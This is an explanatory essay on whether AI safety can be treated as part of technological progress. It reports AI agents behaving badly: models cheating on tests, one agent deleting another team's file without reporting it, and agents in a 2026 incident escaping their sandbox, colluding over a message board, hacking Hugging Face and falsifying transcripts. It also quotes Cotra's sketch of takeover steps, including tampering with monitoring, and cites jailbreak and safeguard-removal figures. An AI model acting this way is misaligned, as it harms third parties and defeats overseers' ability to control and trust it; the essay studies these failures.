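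Countries can do better than this by making treaties, as they did over CFCs, but they also compete. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 draft of the paper, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If so, becoming richer would not by itself make them willing to stop.

A government can also tax a harm to give those who cause it a reason to reduce it, but the rate is hard to set. Nielsen notes that American officials put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden. The danger of an AI system would be much harder to price, since the system may give its users a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed.

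AI companies have a commercial reason to supply some kinds of safety. Customers don't want a chatbot that insults them or ignores their instructions, so the companies train their systems to behave. A strategy paper from RAND, an American research organization, describes an "acceleration" option that relies on this incentive to produce safety as a by-product of making AI useful. Nielsen agrees that the market will supply this kind of safety, but he thinks it may make the larger problem worse. A well-behaved product sells better, which pays for a more powerful one, and the public bears the dangers that customers don't notice. He expects companies to neglect safety work that would slow their growth, even if their employees have good intentions.

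He is less gloomy about societies as a whole. When he was a boy, he and his teachers expected nuclear war, acid rain or the ozone hole to kill huge numbers of people. He now thinks it is easy to mistake not knowing a solution for there being none. People often found the answers late and in ways few had predicted, which he calls "just-in-time safety". His examples are encouraging, but nobody could write such a list if the answer had come too late.

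### When safety needs time

In the growth model, safety rises with wealth. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that safety advances at a steady speed whatever the companies do, and that the risk depends on how far AI capabilities are ahead of it. Suppose capabilities are six steps ahead and safety gains half a step each month. If the companies pause, safety catches up in a year. Some risk remains during the pause, because existing systems are still ahead of what people can make safe, but it shrinks as the gap closes. If the companies don't pause, and capabilities advance faster than half a step a month, the gap grows.

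*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers both by using it and by waiting. Waiting is valuable because adopting the technology can't be undone, and a society that waits can still decide whether to adopt it once it knows more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model doesn't include this benefit, so a pause in it mostly adds years of risk.

Which of these models fits AI depends on where safety comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that it comes from research that uses the same computer chips as the rest of an AI company's work. His numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If a regulator wanted to cap the risk of catastrophe at about 1 percent a month, the most advanced system in his scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so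 safety research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If a company put all its chips into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months.

The regulator also wants to limit the delay, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 more. However the company divides its chips, it can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so a regulator would have to set the rules without knowing whether a company could meet both.

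Gan also found a reason why doing the safety work first may be less of a sacrifice than it sounds. In his scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year. A company that normally used half its chips to develop stronger systems could spend a year on safety, then follow its original schedule a year late using only an eighth of its chips. The rest could go to more safety research or to serving customers. With one such plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent even when safety research is barely productive enough, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Both figures depend on the forecasters' guess that full-speed development would be very dangerous, and someone who doesn't share that guess should expect a smaller difference.

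### Getting the protection first

If protection can come too late, people might try to change the order in which technologies arrive, which is the aim of differential technological development. In the 2019 definition that Nielsen quotes, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the idea, emphasizes technologies that raise or reduce existential risk. The approach doesn't require less progress in total. A country could move its best biologists from making viruses more infectious to developing vaccines faster, and its scientific output might stay the same.

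Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish between changing a dangerous technology to make it safer, building a defense against it, and replacing it with something that does the same job. A containment system makes a nuclear reactor safer, a vaccine defends people against a virus, and solar panels can replace a coal plant. All three can be worth speeding up, but they need different kinds of government support. A replacement can spread because people prefer it, while a defense that protects everyone may need public funding.

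Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a version of this called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants inventors to build technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as systems that clean indoor air, better vaccines and software that is harder to hack. He also cares who controls these technologies. A government could defend its people by watching everyone, but it might abuse the power this gave it, so he prefers defenses that many people can run for themselves.

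Buterin focuses mostly on speeding up defense, while Bostrom's definition also includes holding back dangerous work. Buterin's version is easier to start, since anyone can build an air filter without a treaty, but it offers less protection against a technology for which no defense exists. Nielsen thinks such technologies are possible. If someone found a cheap way to make a small black hole on Earth, he writes, people could protect themselves only by suppressing the research that led to it. He isn't very worried about black holes, but he finds it plausible that some self-replicating machines would be easy to make and very hard to stop.

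Both proposals require people to tell protective technology from dangerous technology before it exists. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that this couldn't be done, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The physics of the early twentieth century looked harmless until it led to nuclear weapons. CFCs made refrigerators safer but also damaged the ozone layer. The order in which technologies arrive matters too. Missile defenses might reduce tensions if every country had them before anybody built missiles, but a country that built them later could attack without fear of retaliation.

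Even work done purely for defense can help an attacker. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against a database of known pathogens, so that nobody can buy the genes of a deadly virus. But the database has to list the dangerous sequences, and that list is useful to someone who wants to build such a virus. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert in the U.S. Army's biodefense program, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

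These cases show that people will make mistakes, but they don't make the sorting hopeless. An air filter removes viruses that nobody has identified yet, and it is hard to see how anyone could turn one into a weapon. A laboratory technique for making viruses spread faster is at the other extreme. Most proposals fall in between, and changing their details can reduce the danger. For example, researchers have built a DNA screening prototype that compares encrypted sequences, so the companies selling DNA never see the list of dangerous sequences and the screening service never sees the customer's order.

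Someone still has to get a safety technology adopted once it exists. When Nielsen wrote, companies that made about 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA had agreed to screen their orders, and no law required the others to. Screening protects everybody, but it costs each company money and sometimes loses it a customer. A person with bad intentions could order from a company that didn't screen.

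## How is the argument applied to AI alignment?

Screening DNA orders costs a company money and wins it few customers. Much of the safety work at AI companies is easier to fund, because people prefer to buy a system that does what they ask. Crawford applied his argument to AI in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published on The Roots of Progress in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Newspapers had just begun to cover the possibility that AI might kill everyone.

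He wrote for readers who like technology and who hear such fears as an attack on it. He asked them to resist the temptation to argue against the predictions of doom until they had worked out what they would think if there were no political fight. He expected them to admit the risks. He wrote that they could do so without believing that AI will develop goals of its own, because ordinary software bugs could cause disasters once AI controls planes, power plants and financial markets.

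In Crawford's central comparison, AI safety mechanisms will be part of progress in AI, just as seat belts were part of progress in cars and clinical trials were part of progress in medicine. Protection came too late for many of the first X-ray technicians, who worked without shielding and lost their hands to radiation damage. With AI, Crawford wants the people who favor the technology to look for its dangers eagerly and early, partly because technologists who dismiss the risks lose credibility, but mainly because finding the risks is part of the work.

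Both of his examples became common practice only with the help of the law. Most drivers didn't wear seat belts until states required it, and drug companies seldom ran controlled trials before 1962. The examples support the claim that safety mechanisms count as progress, but they don't suggest that developers will adopt those mechanisms voluntarily.

One reader of The Roots of Progress newsletter, also strongly in favor of technology, objected that hardly anyone wants no safety at all, and complained instead of "too much safety too soon". The reader argued that language models had almost no control over anything, and that people could improve the safety controls as the technology developed. The first point was fair for chatbots in 2023, but companies have since given access to their internal computer systems to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

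In the 2025 chapter on solutionism, Crawford describes the outside organizations that test new models as "the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI". Before OpenAI released its o1 model, testers checked whether it would help with crimes, cyberattacks or weapons, whether it could copy itself to another system, and whether it would scheme against its user. The comparison fits the testing better than the funding and enforcement behind it. Fire insurers paid for the original laboratory and lost money if it passed an unsafe toaster. The laboratory could withhold its label from a toaster that failed, whereas an AI tester can publish a bad result but can't keep the model off the market.

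Crawford ends the chapter by addressing researchers. He tells them that they see problems before anyone else and that "it is up to you to judge when it is ready", and he calls safety part of their "sacred responsibility". This is a lot to ask of people who work for the companies selling the product. Many of the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX felt pressure from their employer, and most factories fitted guards only after accidents became expensive.

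### How alignment makes a better product

Nielsen compares aligning an AI system to designing a car. The car needs a steering wheel that takes it where the driver wants to go, and buyers will happily pay for that. It also shouldn't be too loud, dirty or fast for everybody else.

Training on human feedback (RLHF) shows how this worked in practice. A language model first learns from a huge amount of writing to predict the next word, so if someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, as if completing a quiz. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. The developers use these rankings to train a second model to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. Finally, they train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

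According to Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), Paul Christiano began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research in the mid-2010s, and the method later played a crucial role in the launch of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The models scored lower on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

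In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users soon taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen (2026) says in *Which Future?* that this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop their training methods. He calls safety of this kind "a fundamental part of progress", a view Crawford shares.

But a method that rewards whatever people approve of will also reward flattery. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It covers sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulating them). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November, scored 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns. Users who enjoy flattery won't complain about it, so the market gives developers little reason to remove it.

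### What safety costs

The stamping press became safer but lost some output, until a redesign made it both safer and faster. One AI safeguard has followed roughly this path. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of the test's jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but the system needed 23.7 percent more computing and refused slightly more harmless requests. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a redesigned version that added only about 1 percent to the computing needed.

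Training a model to refuse can reduce its abilities by more than that. In their 2025 paper *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason through hard problems and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning, and the training that made them safest also harmed their reasoning most. The size of the loss may depend on the order of training, since the safety training came last and could overwrite some of what the models had learned.

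Safety sometimes appears to reduce performance only because of a measurement error. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking puzzles and read through every attempt. The models passed 41.5 percent of the puzzles on average, but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. In the other passes, they cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions on the internet or reading the answers from the computers running the test. If a developer trained the average model never to cheat, its score would drop by about 15 points even though it could solve as many puzzles honestly as before. Customers comparing scores would think the model was weaker, much as shoppers misjudged toasters because they couldn't see the insulation.

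### Which models cheat

Developers call it reward hacking when an AI satisfies the test without doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests for it. Agents work through 25 scenarios in 11 settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

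The table combines results from Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
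| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small gaps mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated one time in five in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8 percent. The large gaps are more informative. If greater capability inevitably led to more cheating, the strongest models would cheat most, but two of the strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among the models that cheat least. Results can also vary widely within one company, as Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

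The scores are what one would expect if engineering effort matters, but they can't prove that it does. A stronger model may cheat less because it can finish more tasks honestly. Some models may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. Nobody outside the companies knows how much work each company put into the problem.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts. That result is for an older model on an early version of a different test. Researchers also differ in what they count. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or guessing an answer from information stored alongside the task. The forum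 post *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that small changes to a task's wording altered how models behaved, and describes such tests as "noisy and easy to game". Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Kouremetis tried the simplest remedy, telling the models not to cheat. The strictest wording, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and some moved from searching the web to probing the test's own computers. Four cheated more when told not to, though each model tried each puzzle only once under each wording, so some of those increases may be chance. The instruction worked a bit like a warning sign on a punch press, which helps but doesn't replace a guard.

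Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own hacking tests, and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor probably missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the result and the institute's warning that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because a more capable model can find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. A falling rate of cheating, like a falling rate of injuries per hour, therefore doesn't guarantee less total harm.

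Tests on one agent at a time may also miss what happens when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too, and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A company that runs hundreds of copies of a model together therefore can't assume that they will cheat as rarely as the model did when tested alone.

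### Insurance, standards and liability

Fire insurers once funded work to make toasters safer because they paid for the fires. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay by the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The company sells insurance, standards and audits for AI systems, so its founders stand to profit if readers agree. In their plan, a standard sets out what a careful company does, auditors check whether companies follow it, and insurers cover the remaining losses. Because insurers pay for accidents, they have reason to charge careless companies more and to keep the standard strict.

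This could work well for common, modest losses such as the deleted file, because insurers can count those and learn which precautions prevent them. It works less well for rare disasters, because there are no past claims to learn from and no company could pay for the worst of them.

A made-up example shows the second problem. Suppose a company releases a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. On average, that risk costs the public $1 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the risk costs the company only $10 million on average. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to the public and $5 million to the company. If the measure cost $50 million, a company that cared only about money would turn it down.

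In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers of advanced AI pay for the harm their systems do whether or not anyone proved carelessness, much as workers' compensation did for factory accidents. He would also let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a company had risked a much larger one. If the system in the example had a one-in-ten chance of first causing such a small accident, a court would have to add about $10 billion to the damages to make the company bear the full $1 billion risk in advance. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that there would be money to pay damages.

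Courts would find that sum hard to calculate, since they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. The remedy also works only if a small accident happens before a large one. Legislators have made little progress even on simpler ideas. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but dropped them in 2025.

### Cars without drivers

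Self-driving cars already have something like the arrangement that the insurance proposals aim for, because a company can expect the claim when one of its robotaxis hits someone. Crawford uses Waymo, the leading company, as his example of extensive early safety testing, and cites a study in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

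The study, by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covered 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have produced about 26 injury claims over that distance, and Waymo's cars produced two. With so few claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 70 percent to nearly 100 percent. Waymo's cars also did far better than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment.

Crawford adds that Waymo has caused no deaths, but in a study this small that is almost no evidence that its cars are safer. US roads have about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about 0.3 deaths over the same distance. Waymo would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show with fair confidence, from deaths alone, that its cars were safer. The company reported that by June 2025 its cars had covered 96 million miles without a driver, with 91 percent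 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Such crashes are frequent enough to make the comparison meaningful, though Waymo did the analysis itself and its cars drove only in a few cities it had carefully mapped.

If these figures hold elsewhere, self-driving is the movement's best AI example, because the cars get safer as the software improves. Cheap rides might lead people to travel more, but at 92 percent fewer injuries per mile, travel would have to increase more than twelvefold to cancel the gain.

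The conditions that made this possible are less common in the rest of AI. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, crashes are hard to hide, and the company that writes the software is liable for its mistakes. Waymo also expanded one city at a time, which is a mild form of restraint. Nobody has a similar record of how often human experts help strangers build weapons. Self-driving cars also differ from some other AI systems because even a car that drives perfectly gives its passenger no new power to harm other people.

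### Obedient but dangerous

Nielsen's objection starts from that last difference. He writes that an "entirely obedient" system that was also extraordinarily powerful could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He therefore says in his 2025 essay that people who argue about whether AI will escape human control are missing the main question, which is how much power AI gives to whoever directs it.

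Even if an aligned system would refuse to help the cult, Nielsen doubts that such refusals can last. At an event held by Kevin Esvelt's research group, participants tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus using two versions of a model whose weights anyone could download. The ordinary version mostly refused. The other, which the researchers had retrained for a few hundred dollars to remove its restrictions, gave some participants nearly all the key information. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen describes the same weakness in Evo 2, a model of DNA. Its makers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but they released the model openly, so anyone with data on those viruses could train it on them. Armies and drug companies will also want unrestricted versions for their own purposes.

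Closed models are harder to alter, but users can still try to get past the safeguards with prompts. Gray Swan found that 2.9 percent of single attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts. In practice, the company may notice and ban the account, a protection that downloaded models lack.

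Nielsen's 2025 essay also gives an example of his worry that well-behaved products fund more powerful ones. He argues that training on human feedback made ChatGPT pleasant to use, and that ChatGPT set off a race for stronger systems, which will bring dangerous abilities sooner. He fears that alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have, in many cases, raised the odds of human extinction, though he says he has never hoped so much to be wrong.

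Christiano answered a version of this charge in 2023. He thought that developers would have found some way to make their models useful without his method, and that holding it back would mainly have hidden how capable the models already were, leading to a more sudden jump later. Nielsen calls the reply thoughtful but unconvincing. The charge depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of alignment work, which neither of them can measure. An unaligned AI could also do great harm without any new weapon if people put it in charge of robots and power grids, and alignment addresses that danger directly.

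Nielsen wants AI systems to stay under control, but he considers this a small part of making AI safe. He compares the problem to fire, saying that people didn't make cities safe by making matches safe. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, mostly on things like better materials, building codes and alarms.

Crawford's list of safety inventions includes the safety match, which lights only when struck on a prepared surface. It prevents accidental fires but does not stop arson, and alignment has much the same strengths and limits. Crawford expects AI to become safe through many layers of protection, as cities became safer from fire, and Nielsen agrees. They differ on what researchers should do next. Nielsen wants them to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens defenses elsewhere in society, and he thinks strengthening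 defenses is nearly always better. He admits that he has no complete plan for building those defenses.

### Who decides whether to build it

Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, objects to solutionism itself, by which Pi means the habit of solving a narrow problem without asking who defined it. Pi finds this habit in the field of AI safety as a whole. Researchers, Pi argues, treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, as inevitable, and work on making it safe without asking whether anyone should build it. Pi points to nuclear weapons and research on human embryos as fields where societies set limits on the research itself.

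Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Crawford, whose solutionism includes law and education. But the charge that he treats AI development as inevitable does fit his 2023 plea. In it, he asks how to develop safe AI and how to develop AI safely, and he urges readers to offer a plan that lets development continue. He expects great benefits from AI and thinks that stopping nuclear power did harm. He could offer these reasons to people who doubt that AI is worth building, but calling safety a part of progress doesn't settle whether it is. Nielsen, who shares Pi's dislike of fatalism, writes that AI timelines are "something we are collectively deciding".

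Pi's second complaint is about power. AI companies fund much of the research on AI safety and hire many of the researchers, so they influence which questions people ask. Organizations that evaluate models often get money from the same funders as the policy groups that recommend more evaluation. Pi's main example is Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who helped draft a California AI bill while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sold evaluations. Hendrycks gave up his shares in 2024 after critics raised the conflict of interest. Gray Swan now publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a policy on its independence.

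Underwriters Laboratories suggests a partial answer to this complaint. The laboratory was never neutral, because insurance companies sponsored it, but those companies lost money whenever it was too lenient. Boeing, by contrast, wanted the employees who certified its aircraft to be quick. A tester with a stake in the result can still be honest if it benefits from finding faults. By that standard, AI companies that choose and pay their own testers are less likely to get an honest test than an insurer would be, so the insurance proposals may do more to answer Pi's objection than another appeal to researchers' consciences.

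Finally, Pi objects to leaving the decisions to experts. Britain's AI safety summit was mostly closed to the public, and the American government's meeting in San Francisco was by invitation only. France did better before its 2025 summit by collecting more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, though mainly from Europe and America. Crawford ends by telling researchers that it is up to them to judge when a technology is ready, which is close to the view Pi criticizes.

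His favorite example of responsible scientists doesn't support leaving it entirely to them. When Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work after the Asilomar conference, the city gave the review to a panel of non-specialist residents. They questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones.

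## Can AI be made safe by learning from its failures?

The residents of Cambridge recommended rules for recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone, but safety measures have usually come after harm. Crawford grants that engineers learned to prevent boiler explosions and plane crashes mostly by studying past ones. He calls this a reliable method whose one fault was that the deaths came first. He thinks people now have to anticipate more because newer technology can do more damage, but he admits that this is hard. Nobody suspected at first that X-rays were dangerous, since people could neither see nor feel them. Even a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, predicted that bacteria would become resistant to it, and doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway.

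When Crawford posted his 2023 plea on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, one reader replied that there are two kinds of solutionist. Optimistic solutionists expect almost any serious attempt at safety to work and mistakes to be mild enough to learn from. Pessimistic solutionists think safety is possible but very hard, because the first ten ideas will fail for complicated reasons, nobody has a simple way to test whether a system is safe, and a single mistake might kill everyone.

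The reader thought AI was a problem that warranted pessimism. Crawford likes the example of chemists who learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. The reader pointed out that if the chemistry had been harder, the world would have needed strict rationing as well as a huge research program. Optimistic and pessimistic solutionists both want to solve the problem, so calling oneself a solutionist doesn't settle how hard the problem is.

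### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of MIRI, make the pessimist's case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. A system much more capable than its makers, with goals they didn't intend, could prevent them from correcting it or switching it off, so people might not survive the first serious failure to learn from it. Engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but those systems, unlike a superhuman one, couldn't have killed everyone.

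Yudkowsky (2026) makes the same point by analogy in *Irretrievability or Murphy's curse of oneshotness upon ASI*. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, even if they stay the same person, because a thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, he writes, "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence".

He also describes two space probes. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers on Earth could correct faults by sending new software to Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another message. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapors had leaked and built up during the 11-month flight. Engineers knew the relevant physics extremely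 well and had tested the probe on the ground, but their tests hadn't reproduced a flight that long. Yudkowsky says that AI developers understand the inside of their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

The Viking story is the more useful of the two for thinking about AI. A company's plan to retrain any model that misbehaves would fail if the misbehavior included deceiving the people who do the retraining.

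Several researchers had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which Yudkowsky published in 2022. Paul Christiano expected people to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they could do it well, which would give researchers chances to catch them. Joe Carlsmith wrote that people "still get to learn from non-existential failures", and might even catch an AI trying to take over. On this view, small failures teach people a good deal before the worst can happen.

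Yudkowsky replies that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. A commenter who defended him compared it to asking whether a painter will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and being told that selling paintings brings in money. The dispute is then about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Another commenter noted that the essay has no argument that could settle this. That is fair, since stories about lost space probes show that careful people can fail, but not how often they do. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) similarly finds that the book's argument depends on unresolved questions.

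Some commenters thought the answer depends instead on how a badly aligned AI behaves. If it mostly cheats on tasks or does foolish things, people will survive to fix it, but they may not if it secretly tries to gain power. Others pointed out that an AI attempting a takeover might also get only one try, though one of them doubted that people would respond to a failed attempt by permanently preventing further attempts.

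The speed of learning matters too, because developers won't stop after one dangerous system. Suppose the first such system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the second 5 percent and the third 3.3 percent, with each system's risk equal to 10 percent divided by its number in the sequence. Humanity then has about a 47 percent chance of surviving a thousand systems and a 24 percent chance of surviving a million, and the chance keeps falling toward zero as more are built. If people learn faster, so that the risk is 10 percent divided by the square of that number (10 percent, 2.5, 1.1), the chance of surviving every system ever built is 84 percent.

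### A break-in with six weeks' warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had told the agents to hack only the software in the test, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed when they found a way to talk to one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

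| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | An agent gets onto the internet, which OpenAI had blocked |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of behavior |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity crashes a shared service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the agents' message board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
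| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, who by then have taken control of one of its own research clusters |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

The people at OpenAI who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board their colleagues had noticed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. Before the Dulles crash, United's warning about the mountain never reached pilots at another airline, TWA, whereas OpenAI's warning failed to reach the right people within the same company.

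OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board within a week and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most of them had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had got it, so they looked for information that would help them fool the grader. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

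OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from any of this. Some refused to take part. One hesitated because attacking a real company was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI then paused part of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they train or take tests with access to tools. Serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. New training rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken. OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and controls that its customers' version of ChatGPT has, and found that these could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

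These changes support the people who expect to learn from smaller failures. An alarming failure did limited damage and taught the AI's makers something they could use. But most of the remedies already existed. OpenAI had reasoning monitors but hadn't run them on this test, and it calculates that they would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. The steel mill where Angelo Guira died could also have fitted its guard plate earlier.

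Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a darker conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She felt that, compared with known cheating six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". For the rest, she wrote, agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, tamper with the monitoring, and recruit each new model as the company handed over more of its work. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Her 50 percent is an impression, because no scale exists for measuring how far along a takeover is, though she had read the evidence.

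Her reason for calling this perhaps the last clear warning is stronger. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader and weren't trying very hard to hide from people. If they had tried harder to hide, investigators might have learned much less.

### Industrial accident or bad goal?

Five months before the attack, Crawford had discussed two ways AI might fail. It might steadily pursue the wrong goal, or it might act erratically, with no consistent goal. He quoted a summary of Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which examines which failure is more likely in a capable AI. The researchers ran models many times on the same tasks and separated errors that were the same each time, as one would expect from a model with a wrong goal, from errors that varied between runs. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that varied.

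Anthropic concluded that if this holds for more powerful systems, people should expect failures that resemble "industrial accidents". Alignment researchers should then spend more effort on cheating and on goals that go wrong during training, and less on preventing systems from relentlessly pursuing goals that nobody trained into them.

Crawford thought people had underrated the danger of AI failures that resemble industrial accidents. He doubted that the finding would last, because developers are quickly making AI more coherent, and a more coherent system can pursue a wrong goal more effectively. He also saw no reason to worry less about the classic form of misalignment, in which an AI steadily pursues something its makers didn't want. Both dangers can exist, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

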